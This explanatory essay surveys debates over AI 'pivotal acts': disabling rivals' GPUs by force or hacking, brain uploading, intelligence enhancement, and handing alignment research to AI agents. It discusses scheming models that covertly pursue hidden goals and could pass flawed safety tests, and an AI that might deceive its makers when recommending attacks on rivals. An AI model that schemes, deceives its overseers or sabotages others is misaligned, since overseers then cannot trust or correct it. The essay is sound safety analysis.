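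Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that, even with alignment solved, he knew of no realistic way for anyone to get into a position to use the machines in anything like the current world. He wrote that neither the owners of the big AI laboratories nor their governments would knowingly go along with a pivotal act. The closest he could come to a realistic scenario was that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might form a secret team or make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. He still found that much easier to imagine than safely aligning the AI.

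### Critch on planning to use force

When Critch published *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* in April 2022, he had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted AGI laboratories to shut down their rivals by force. Others joked about it, but it was hard to tell whether they were serious. Critch used "force" to mean methods that violate or threaten private property or the norms of public communication, which includes sabotage that hurts nobody and automated propaganda campaigns against a competitor.

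He first argued that a company does harm just by planning such an act. It has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions will become reluctant to work with the company. As it grows and its staff no longer all know one another, a new colleague with ordinary outside opinions starts to look like a potential defector. If the team obtains a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves or shut the team down, which makes rash decisions hard to prevent.

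As people change jobs, rivals hear about the plan to destroy their hardware. If they think the winner intends to disable everyone else, they have a reason to race harder and take more risks. They may also fear for their physical safety, since a raid could go wrong and injure them.

Critch gave no case histories, so these predictions rest on a general understanding of how organisations behave. They are plausible for a company whose intentions leak. A company that kept its plan secret would avoid frightening its rivals, but the secrecy would probably worsen distrust among its own staff.

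Critch accepted that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care, and that if the first developer succeeds and other projects carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. He argued that these premises show only that somebody has to stop the other projects, not that the first developer should use its AGI to destroy their hardware. He expected a company approaching AGI to develop other surprising capabilities on the way, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

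Several readers denied that the people he was criticising had committed a fallacy, because those people had considered persuading governments and thought it hopeless. One reader argued that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan for somebody who has no way to make the United Nations care. This is a fair defence of the more careful supporters of force, but their argument then has a third premise, a forecast that nobody else will act in time.

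Critch's last point was that AGI companies should not plan to build the capability to destroy hardware themselves. He did think humanity should develop a quick way to disable computers without explosives, for emergencies such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet or a country that is developing one recklessly. Most people similarly accept that police may carry firearms but a company may not use them against its competitors. Critch also worried that an AGI that carries out or even recommends an attack on rivals' hardware might be deceiving its makers. In the sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argued for spreading the work over many people and institutions, which requires more coordination but may involve less extreme risks.

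### Whether anyone else would act

Yudkowsky dismissed a shared emergency capability as obviously impossible in real life. He challenged Critch to first get a ban on gain-of-function research, which gives viruses or bacteria new abilities, such as spreading more easily between people. He thought this should be vastly simpler. John, another commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, pointed out that governments had seen frightening demonstrations and had plenty of regulatory ideas, yet the world had not banned the research. He added that AI should be harder to ban because people already know what a plague looks like, and gain-of-function research offers no giant economic reward.

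Another reader doubted the comparison, since an engineered virus threatens individual people much more than states. Governments protect their own power, so a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow one might do more to persuade them. Someone replied that COVID-19 had strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China. If that is right, governments can suffer badly from a kind of danger and still not ban research into it. But this is a single precedent, from a technology that endangers everyone rather than governments in particular.

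John also thought that a group aiming to act alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than one trying to get the major governments to act together, even allowing for how other people would react. Critch replied that John was treating the act as if nothing led up to it and ignoring the damage done by the intention. John said that Critch had listed the problems with one option without comparing it with the other. He was right that the comparison matters, but he gave no grounds for his estimate, and the comparison must also include what happens after a failure. A failed campaign for a treaty mostly leaves the danger unchanged, while a failed attack on the world's AI hardware could start a war or leave a misaligned AI at large.

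A reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* suggested a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which more of one makes up for less of the other. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need no AI. He thought neither was plausible, so a realistic strategy needs some of both. He also argued that weaker and less general AI is safer to align and test. Together, these points give a project a safety reason to seek allies, because each ally reduces what its AI has to do. They also weaken Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, since how much the AI must do depends on who is helping.

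Political support can change suddenly. The same reader thought that a shock can change politicians' priorities without making them any wiser, so people who have prepared benefit. For example, anyone who had met American drug regulators, built vaccine factories and designed emergency trials before COVID-19 would have found rapid approval much easier to get.

Another commenter took a position between Critch's and John's. He argued that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but that well-meaning people who happen to be able to commit one perhaps should. He didn't think this norm would speed up the race, because people who want to seize power will do so regardless. He agreed that a team might act before making sure its own AI was aligned, but thought it could weigh that risk against the risk of waiting. He asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically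 biased in weighing these risks.

This can go wrong even if the teams are unbiased. Suppose five teams reach this position, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its AI is safe to use. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone because any member can act alone. If no team could act until a second had independently reached the same conclusion about its own AI, the chance of a mistaken act would fall to about 8%. This supports Critch's preference for involving more than one institution, provided the institutions don't all make the same error.

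### What governments would do

A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* was surprised that people so sceptical of regulation weren't equally sceptical of pivotal acts. He expected the nearest state to seize any project that revealed it had AGI. He argued that intelligence can provide a design, but someone then has to create the supply chains, factories and machinery, and a smarter designer doesn't speed up that work much. The strength of this objection depends mostly on how long the preparations take and how visible they are. A government would have plenty of time to notice a project that spent years building unfamiliar machines, but it might act too late if an AI could do everything in a small laboratory within weeks, as Yudkowsky's picture of molecular engineering suggests.

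Another reader asked what the team would do after melting the GPUs. He argued that every government on Earth would regard the team as an enemy, and that countries would rebuild their chip factories in a more hostile world than before. The team would need an AI that could defeat every army, and would then have to govern the world or persuade existing governments to go along. Building such an AI safely seemed to him not much easier than building a fully aligned one, which a narrow task was supposed to make unnecessary.

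John conceded that melting the existing GPUs would not be pivotal unless something stopped people from making new ones. But he thought an act might avoid provoking governments, for instance by using AI-driven propaganda, or that machines that were very hard to eradicate might keep destroying GPUs. He didn't propose these as realistic plans. The other reader regarded the propaganda as another way of taking over the world, and expected chip designers to create chips that fell outside whatever definition of a GPU the machines used.

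Singapore's help would raise similar problems. A critic of Yudkowsky's suggestion pointed out that a small country that had just destroyed a lot of other people's property would come under enormous pressure, and that larger countries would be tempted to seize the AGI and the team. Yudkowsky had already observed that machines able to find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things too, or at least credibly threaten to. That threat might well deter an invasion, but other countries would have only the owners' word that the machines would be used only on GPUs.

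A later critic objected that advocates of pivotal acts were trying to turn a political problem into a technical one. Stopping people from building AGI restricts their freedom, so either most people agree to the restriction and enforce it on the rest, or a minority with overwhelming power imposes it on everyone. He considered "pivotal act" a euphemism for the second option, and thought people would object to the weapon even if it never killed anyone. If the world did agree to such an act, it would be regulation with an unusual means of enforcement. A defender replied that rules strict enough to prevent AI training across many home computers also look quite authoritarian, and the critic agreed. A strict ban would still be harsh if people consented to it, but they would have some say over what the enforcers do next.

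### Breaking into networks and preventing AI development

By late 2026 AI models had become very good at finding software flaws and breaking into computer networks. Hacking was one of the kinds of force on Critch's list, and it doesn't require molecular machines. In the discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, one commenter had imagined an AI that spends a month finding a few bugs and then builds something like Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. He was responding to another commenter's argument that anyone able to destroy all competing projects should conclude that AI was about to improve very fast, which wouldn't follow if some ordinary bugs were enough to destroy them.

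Another reader doubted that they would be enough. Stuxnet had a single target, which its makers understood in detail, and by his estimate it destroyed only about a tenth of the centrifuges. A pivotal act of this kind would have to reach every serious rival. Some computers are not connected to the internet, companies keep backups elsewhere, and there are always chips in storage. Even a very successful attack might set the victims back by months without preventing them from starting again. They would also learn which flaws to repair, and they could use AI to help.

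Lasting prevention would require finding every new project as well as the existing ones. Skilled hackers might help inspectors locate hidden data centres, but they couldn't stop factories from making chips or erase what researchers know. Someone would still need enough authority or military power to enforce a ban against governments that rejected it.

Even complete control of the chips would become less effective as algorithms improved. According to an OpenAI analysis cited by Ngo, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. If a ban limited every developer to a hundredth of the compute that AGI would need when the ban began, the requirement would fall to the permitted level in about eight and a half years at that rate. With a limit of a thousandth, it would take about thirteen years. Researchers with so little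 hardware would probably make slower progress, so the ban might hold for longer.

In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky accepted that the great powers could keep AGI locked away through seven years of such progress if they controlled all the specialised chips. He said this would require AGI to be like nuclear weapons, with clearly marked dangers and no growing reward for increasing its power. He worried more about a change as large as the arrival of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, after which governments might have to control individual GPUs.

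AI can therefore help a company harm its rivals well before it can help stop them permanently. This is a problem for anyone considering a pivotal act of this kind, because the fear and racing that Critch described can begin once rivals believe an attack is possible, while the benefit depends on an attack that is nearly complete and very hard to reverse. The same hacking abilities are also the kind of surprising capability that Critch wanted companies to demonstrate to outsiders, so observers can now see whether governments respond.

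## Making human researchers faster or more intelligent

A pivotal act doesn't have to take anything away from rival developers. The careful first developer could leave everyone's chips alone and instead upload alignment researchers' brains to computers, which would give them more time to think, or make them more intelligent through biological enhancement.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

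In Arbital's example, an AI uploads fifty researchers and runs them 10,000 times faster than real time. In a calendar year the group does 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 researcher-years of work. Hiring 500,000 people for a year would not achieve the same, because many ideas depend on earlier ones, and the uploads have 10,000 years to work through them in order. If the nearest rival is a month behind, the uploads have more than 800 years to work before it catches up.

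They would gain much less on work that depends on the outside world. A laboratory experiment that takes a day would keep them waiting for 27 years of their own time, and so would a day-long training run on ordinary chips. The example therefore suits an alignment problem that people can solve mostly by thinking.

Arbital counts uploading the fifty researchers as pivotal because it changes the best strategy, even though the uploads don't make any AI safe and might never find out how to. Instead of racing the rest of the world at equal speed, the researchers have almost unlimited time to check their work. In the card game, uploading is the card that raises the share of red among the remaining aces from 10% to 90% while the dealer keeps dealing.

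This requires a very capable AI. The one in the example can build and deploy molecular machines, and it can correctly interpret an instruction to build a device that scans brains and runs them fast with as little error as possible. Its makers have also forbidden it to model human minds in any detail, so it has to design a working device without simulating a whole brain, even as a test. Uploading is much less provocative than melting other people's GPUs, but it requires the same kind of molecular engineering, so Yudkowsky's doubts that anyone can safely build an AI that good at it also apply here.

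The scan itself could also be dangerous. Arbital's list of existential catastrophes includes a scenario in which a very detailed brain scan reveals how the cortex and cerebellum work, and somebody quickly builds a misaligned AI on the same principles.

### Why five IQ points don't count

A calculation by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment before turning to intelligence enhancement, helps explain why Arbital excludes an expensive, unreliable gain of five IQ points. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. In his *FAQ* on weak methods (2026), he supposes that a random tenth of the population uses a method that adds 7.5 points, or half a standard deviation, to each user's score. People who would have scored 152.5 now score 160. Because the number of people falls steeply at high scores, scores of 160 or more become about seven times as common among users and about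 1.6 times as common overall.

With five points instead of 7.5, the overall increase is about 30%. That would be a considerable benefit, but Arbital's method doesn't work reliably on people who are already very bright, so it would add few of them. Even a reliable version would mostly produce more people like today's best researchers. If those researchers can't solve alignment in the time available, having 30% more of them probably won't change the outcome. Benson-Tilsen also thinks that going from an IQ of 130 to 160 increases a person's contribution to the world much more than going from 100 to 130, though he marks the claim as needing a citation.

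### What neuroscientists can map and simulate

Emulating a brain means reproducing its internal workings closely enough that the copy behaves like the original, and for the same reasons. Researchers need a map of the connections between neurons, recordings of living neurons, and a computer model that fits both. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They found that no method had yet captured every electrical spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species.

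Mapping has advanced faster than recording. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first map of a roundworm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. For a complete human map to cost around a billion dollars, it would have to fall to one cent, according to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). He gives these figures for how far the work has got:

| Animal | Neurons | Map of connections | Most advanced simulation |
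|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete | Basic model of all the neurons |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Whole-brain model that reproduces an act of feeding and grooming, with most of the brain silenced |
| Mouse | 70 million | Small parts only | 50,000 neurons from the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Small parts only | All 86 billion, much simplified, at 1/120 of normal speed |

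The human simulation is less impressive than its neuron count suggests. A team at Fudan University in China ran it on 14,000 GPUs in 2024, simulating about five minutes of brain activity. They extrapolated the wiring from a scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections.

Schons thinks that a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish could arrive within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human emulation could easily cost ten times as much and come 20 to 50 years later. He doubts that AI will shorten the schedule by much, because much of the work is slow physical operations on tissue. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts the goal a few decades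 away, but its estimate is hardly independent, because one of the institute's scientists helped write the 2025 report.

The first human emulation would still not be one of Arbital's fifty researchers. Schons expects it to combine data from many brains and to lack any one person's memories or personality. Somebody would have to teach it, and most current brain models can't learn because their connections never change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a sceptical essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that an emulation of this kind might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Learning over hours and days depends on chemical processes inside neurons that researchers understand poorly and can't observe in an intact brain.

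The essay also disputes how fast uploads could run. A realistic simulation has to update every neuron about every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. The author estimates that one upload would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, and that the calculations for each step would take about 11 microseconds. At five times normal speed, each step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the chips to communicate. At ten times, it can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the calculations. At 10,000 times, it could last only 10 nanoseconds, in which light travels three metres.

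Fifty uploads running at five times normal speed would do 250 researcher-years of work per calendar year, 2,000 times less than in the example. They would cost about $17.5 billion a year to run at the essay's assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip. Hiring 250 human senior experts at the essay's figure of $200 an hour would cost about $100 million a year.

The author made many of these estimates with help from the AI model Claude and describes them as rough. They also apply only to racks of present-day chips, on which uploading fifty people looks like an expensive way to add researchers. An AI with molecular machines might build hardware much better suited to running uploads. The estimates therefore don't refute Arbital's example, but they do show how much of its benefit depends on the most demanding thing the AI would have to do.

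*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers what would happen if superintelligent AI took over the work of emulating human brains. The brain tissue would still have to soak, swell and pass under thousands of microscopes, and someone would have to test the method on mice first. The author estimates that this would take at least about six months, and thinks more than a year is more likely. The first developer of superintelligent AI would have to stay ahead throughout. Scanning also destroys the brain, so each researcher would have to agree to die in the hope that the copy works.

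### What genetics might deliver, and when

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) sets a target of many people with an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above the average. On a normal distribution, about one person in a trillion would score that high. He thinks the philosophical problems involved in making AGI safely are too hard for anyone alive to solve in the few decades available.

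His preferred method is germline engineering, in which parents have a child from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with high intelligence. Existing genetic scores explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that, so he conservatively estimates it at one third. If a laboratory could produce a genome ten standard deviations above average on the score, the child's expected IQ would be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, above average.

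Some children would exceed that average. If their scores varied as much as other people's do, about one in ten thousand would reach 205. The calculation assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up far outside the range anyone has observed, and Benson-Tilsen calls the numbers in his summary table made up.

Nobody can yet make such a child. The main obstacle is epigenetic. The cell must also carry the right chemical marks, which control when genes switch on, or the embryo won't develop normally. Clinics can already choose among embryos from fertility treatment by their genetic scores, but Benson-Tilsen puts the average gain from this at a little under half a standard deviation. Editing adults' brain cells would help people sooner. His optimistic upper limit for the gain from that is two or three standard deviations, because the edits would miss many cells, could damage DNA, and would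 come too late for genes that act in childhood.

In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), one of his essays on human intelligence amplification (HIA), he guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong germline engineering technically possible in five to ten years. A critic of *New cause area*, a post that recommends work on enhancement, pointed out that the resulting children would not be active researchers for another 20 to 25 years. Together, these estimates put the first of them at work between about 2051 and 2061, counting from 2026. Another commenter guessed 50 years, because he expected doctors to wait until a cautiously modified generation had reached adulthood before attempting larger changes.

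Methods for enhancing adults may not be much faster to develop than germline engineering, which Benson-Tilsen calls "reprogenetics". In his *FAQ* on whether reprogenetics would come too late (2026), he argued that billions of living people provide data on which genes matter, but no comparable data show how to improve an adult brain. A researcher who tries something on a volunteer may wait a year for a single result, and people get better at intelligence tests with practice. He expects such research to take decades unless somebody funds it on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

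Many people expect AGI well before any of these dates. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that it will probably arrive within five to ten years. The commenter who guessed 50 years for enhancement expected AGI in five to twenty years and superintelligence one to ten years after that. Benson-Tilsen accepts that germline engineering is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but he doesn't think anyone should be confident that it will. He argued that current AI gets most of its ability by copying what people have worked out, and is much worse than people at forming good new concepts. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is hard to explain as copying, although, as Williams allowed, the ability behind it may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

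He also argued that enhancement is worth hastening even if AGI will probably come first. Suppose that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, that its arrival is fatal, and that enhanced people will eventually remove the danger. If they do so in year 40 instead of year 50, the chance of survival rises by 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about five percentage points. It rises by about one point if the annual chance of AGI is 10%, and by only about a hundredth of a point if it is 20%. The argument is therefore weak for somebody who expects AGI within five years.

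### Enhanced people might speed up AI too

One objection to enhancement is that enhanced people could choose to build AI, and Benson-Tilsen collected every version of it he could think of. AI research pays well and attracts people who like technical puzzles. It also benefits more from extra talent than alignment research does, because people can try many ideas in parallel, see which ones work and combine them. Alignment researchers get much less feedback, and often have to understand one obstacle before they can see the next. If enhancement speeds up both fields but AI research more, it shortens the time available for alignment.

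Regulation might fall behind as well. Governments can detect huge data centres, but brilliant theorists with ordinary computers are much harder to find, and their work depends more than most on difficult new ideas. Explaining the danger to voters and negotiating rules takes time and patience, and a group of geniuses may do little to speed it up.

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* observed that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them are working to reduce the risk from AI. He concluded that the ability to recognise what matters most doesn't increase much with intelligence. This is one of the few pieces of real-world evidence in the debate. Given this evidence, we can't safely assume that people far above that level would work on alignment, though it doesn't show how they would behave.

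Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, had argued the opposite using a reversal test. If making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, and today's level is unlikely to be optimal, then making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. The first premise is doubtful, since a less intelligent humanity might never have worked out how to build AGI. His better argument is that building a safe AI requires more understanding than building a dangerous one, so a shortage of good ideas holds back safe AI more than dangerous AI. He also hopes that cleverer AI researchers would recognise the danger sooner, and that the rest would find it harder to ignore warnings from people plainly more able than themselves. Neither argument shows whether alignment would catch up before somebody finished a misaligned AGI.

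### Altered values and pressure inside the winning group

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that enhanced people pose no major alignment problem because they would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. This is reasonable for the modestly smarter people the page describes, but less reassuring for people seven standard deviations above average intelligence, since nobody has met anyone that intelligent.

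The danger is greater for uploads. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that the deeper parts of the brain, which have a lot to do with what people want, contain more varied structures than the cortex and are harder to model. An emulation might therefore reason well but want different things from the person it copies. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that if drugs and small genetic differences can noticeably change a person's thinking and character, slight errors in an emulation might too.

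In *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, Thomas Cederborg went further and assumed that nearly everything goes well. He imagined a group that keeps improving its method of enhancement and, as a precaution, tries each new version on only a quarter of its members. The group builds a limited AI that uploads them all, keeps them sane and permanently removes the threat from rival projects. The members then have unlimited time to decide what goals to give a sovereign, an AI that will act on its own. A majority can vote to launch one, or to take the vote away from members whose enhancement has gone wrong.

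Then the most recently enhanced members discover that their values have changed. If the others find out, they may disenfranchise the newest members, who therefore have a strong reason to launch a sovereign first. A popular proposal for the sovereign's goals already exists, and the newest members are the cleverest people in the group and probably among the most persuasive. They can truthfully warn that further enhancement might produce someone with alien values, without mentioning that it already has, and so get the group to hurry even though nobody outside is forcing it to.

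Cederborg worries that the proposal will have a flaw and that the sovereign will then do exactly what it specifies. His example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In this version, delegates representing everyone negotiate over what the AI should do. It gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others, a flaw that went unnoticed for years. Cederborg argued that being able to make an AI pursue a given goal doesn't make someone good at judging the goal, just as people who can land a man on the moon may be unable to predict how the landing will affect society.

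He offered this as a possibility and didn't estimate how likely it is. It depends partly on the voting rules. A rule that nobody can lose their vote would remove the motive for haste, but it would also give people with altered values a permanent share of control. Ordinary politics can create the same pressure to act quickly. In another of his cases, a shrinking majority launches its preferred AI while it still has the votes. At 10,000 times normal speed, the group would live through more than a year of such a quarrel every hour, so outsiders could do very little about it.

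### Enhancement without an AI

Some people who once hoped for an AI-enabled pivotal act now favour enhancement, because they no longer expect anyone to align the AI that would perform it. Enhancement avoids the circular problem of needing an aligned AI to gain the time to align AI. Yudkowsky, for example, said in a remark quoted beneath *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that he no longer believed our civilisation would solve alignment, even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, unless it enhanced human intelligence first. One supporter of uploading as a peaceful pivotal act came to a similar conclusion, and wanted humanity to stop AI development and leave alignment to a more capable generation.

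Enhancement takes decades without an AI to speed it up, so this plan depends on a halt to AI development. Benson-Tilsen asked what a pause is for if nobody uses it to make the world safer. If enhancement is the only lasting solution, he argued, achieving it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. A gene-editing researcher quoted in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* still thought that people working now were the most likely to solve alignment, but he worried that the world might get a pause and have no plan for using it.

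Benson-Tilsen also hoped that the prospect of many human geniuses would weaken the case for AGI, since the geniuses could cure diseases and invent things without endangering everyone. A critic replied that companies are building AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to cost less and arrive much sooner than any genius.

A halt would have to be unusually durable. If it has the same chance of collapsing every year, that chance must be no more than about 2.7% for the halt to have a 50% chance of lasting 25 years. At 5% a year, the chance of lasting that long is 28%, and at 10% it is 7%. Even people who want to slow AI down often have a shorter period in mind. In July 2026, the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" (Axios, *First look*, 2026). If germline engineering were ready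 after five years, the first enhanced children would be about four years old when that decade ended.

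## Handing alignment research to AI systems

A company can add AI researchers just by running more copies of a model, while enhanced children would need decades to grow up. If the copies can do alignment research while they are still too weak to be dangerous, they might solve the alignment problem for the stronger systems that come next. This approach is the leading candidate for a weak pivotal act. It doesn't require attacking a rival's chips or scanning a brain, and parts of the work have already begun.

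### From Superalignment to the plans of 2026

OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human and run it on a vast amount of compute. That researcher would align a somewhat more capable system, which would then align an even more capable one. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the company's compute. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the team also planned to train misaligned models deliberately to test how well the automated researcher worked.

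The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved it after Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike complained that safety had come second to new products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. He moved to Anthropic, where he has continued this line of research. The team broke up before anyone had built the automated researcher, so its end is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about whether the plan would work.

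Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a current version, which they go on to criticise:

1. People build AI agents that can do the practical part of alignment research, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests. They check that these agents are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
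2. The agents and human researchers study the next generation of agents, which is only slightly more capable, and look for ways to align it.
3. They combine their results into an estimate of the probability that the next generation is scheming.
4. If that probability is low enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which join the research, and the cycle starts again.
5. People hand over more of the work each time, and give the agents the main responsibility once they outperform humans at every relevant task.

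Anthropic is working openly on the early stages of this handover, and in August 2026 it argued that alignment research has to become more automated to keep pace "as AI begins to build itself". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI does a large amount of their research and development. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also list automated AI research among the capabilities their safety policies track. The companies are therefore likely to automate capabilities research whether or not anyone automates alignment research.

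### Why it might work

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argued that in almost every field of research, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. He also expected that by the time AI can double the speed of AI research, it will be able to speed up alignment research greatly. On this view, each system only has to help people understand the next one a little better, not solve the whole problem, and people can check its work as they go.

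In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) described a race between two feedback loops. In one, AI helps build more capable AI, and in the other it strengthens three "security factors": the ability to develop new capabilities safely, the ability to judge how risky a system is, and the ability to hold back development when it is too risky. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI can greatly strengthen these factors but people can still control it. Byrnes reads Yudkowsky as expecting AI to become able to kill everyone before it can help this much.

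Carlsmith's proposal covers more than automated alignment research. It also includes an AI that finds convincing evidence of danger or helps inspectors verify a treaty, even if that AI never produces a good idea about alignment. In a second essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he was more hopeful about experimental work, which people can check fairly well, than about conceptual work, which they can't. He thought success with experimental work could help with conceptual work.

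### Experiments on problems with a score

The most impressive result so far comes from weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for the problem of humans supervising something smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels the examples used to train a stronger one. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

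In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on a set of mathematics problems and 0.47 on a set of programming problems, neither of which they had worked on. The second method the team tested this way did well on mathematics but made the programming results worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledged that the company had picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, because it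 has a single objective score.

A larger experiment followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model, and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the methods and rejected any that made the model noticeably less capable. In all ten cases, the leading method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen.

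The team also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of work on average. The comparison favored the agents, since the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But being able to make so many attempts is the main advantage of an automated researcher, and each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, against $150 for a human. Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents.

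These results illustrate a gap in Yudkowsky's argument that an AI either does something humans could already do, or is clever enough to be dangerous. The agents mostly combined and adjusted published methods in ways people could understand, but nobody would have hired enough researchers to try all these variations.

In one further test, the agent was slightly less capable than the model it was training, as the plan requires. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, the agent had been working to raise the model's score on that same audit, and the early version had already had some alignment training. The gap in ability was also tiny, 156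 to 158 on a general index of AI capability. Chen and his co-authors didn't test whether the good behaviour survives further training on other tasks.

### Recognising a good idea

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI couldn't produce anything that humans could check and that would also be enough to save the world. He and Soares add, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust with the job. These objections support each other, because people who can't tell a good solution from a bad one have to rely on the AI's honesty, which is what they were trying to establish.

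Christiano's comparison with other fields works best where people can test the work directly. An engineer who can't design a better engine can still measure how much fuel one burns. Testing an alignment method this way would mean building a system that could overpower everyone and seeing whether it does, so researchers have to judge the method from weaker systems and indirect signs.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models can judge alignment research before anyone carries it out. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments, then asked experienced safety researchers to rate them. When the researchers worked separately, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they talked in pairs and the team dropped low-confidence judgements. The final benchmark keeps only 92 pairs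 of proposals with a clear difference in ratings, on which humans agree about 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the human verdict on 60% of these pairs, and most models did little better than chance.

With so few pairs, the models' scores are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The human figure is more troubling for the plan, because if experts can barely agree on which proposals are promising, they will find it hard to train an AI to choose well or to notice when it chooses badly. Christiano could reply that the benchmark tests only the choice of direction, and that checking finished work is easier. Models also seem weaker on details than on broad direction. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched the human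 communities' general directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that handing alignment research to AI could end in disaster even if every agent is honest. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can verify success, from "fuzzy" ones that call for judgement. Making AI more capable is mostly crisp, because a developer can train a model and see how it scores. Alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is unreliable, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a large one. Agents that learn from human approval will make mistakes on these tasks, and those that remain will tend to be mistakes human reviewers miss.

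They are especially worried about the third step, in which researchers combine many results into one probability. Ten papers may all suggest that a system is safe and all be wrong because they share an assumption. Suppose that a new system has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and that researchers give it ten tests. An honest system passes every test, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent and the system passes all ten, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the tests share a flaw that lets every scheming system through, the probability is about 9%. Researchers who overlooked the shared flaw could run every test correctly and still underestimate the probability of scheming roughly ninetyfold.

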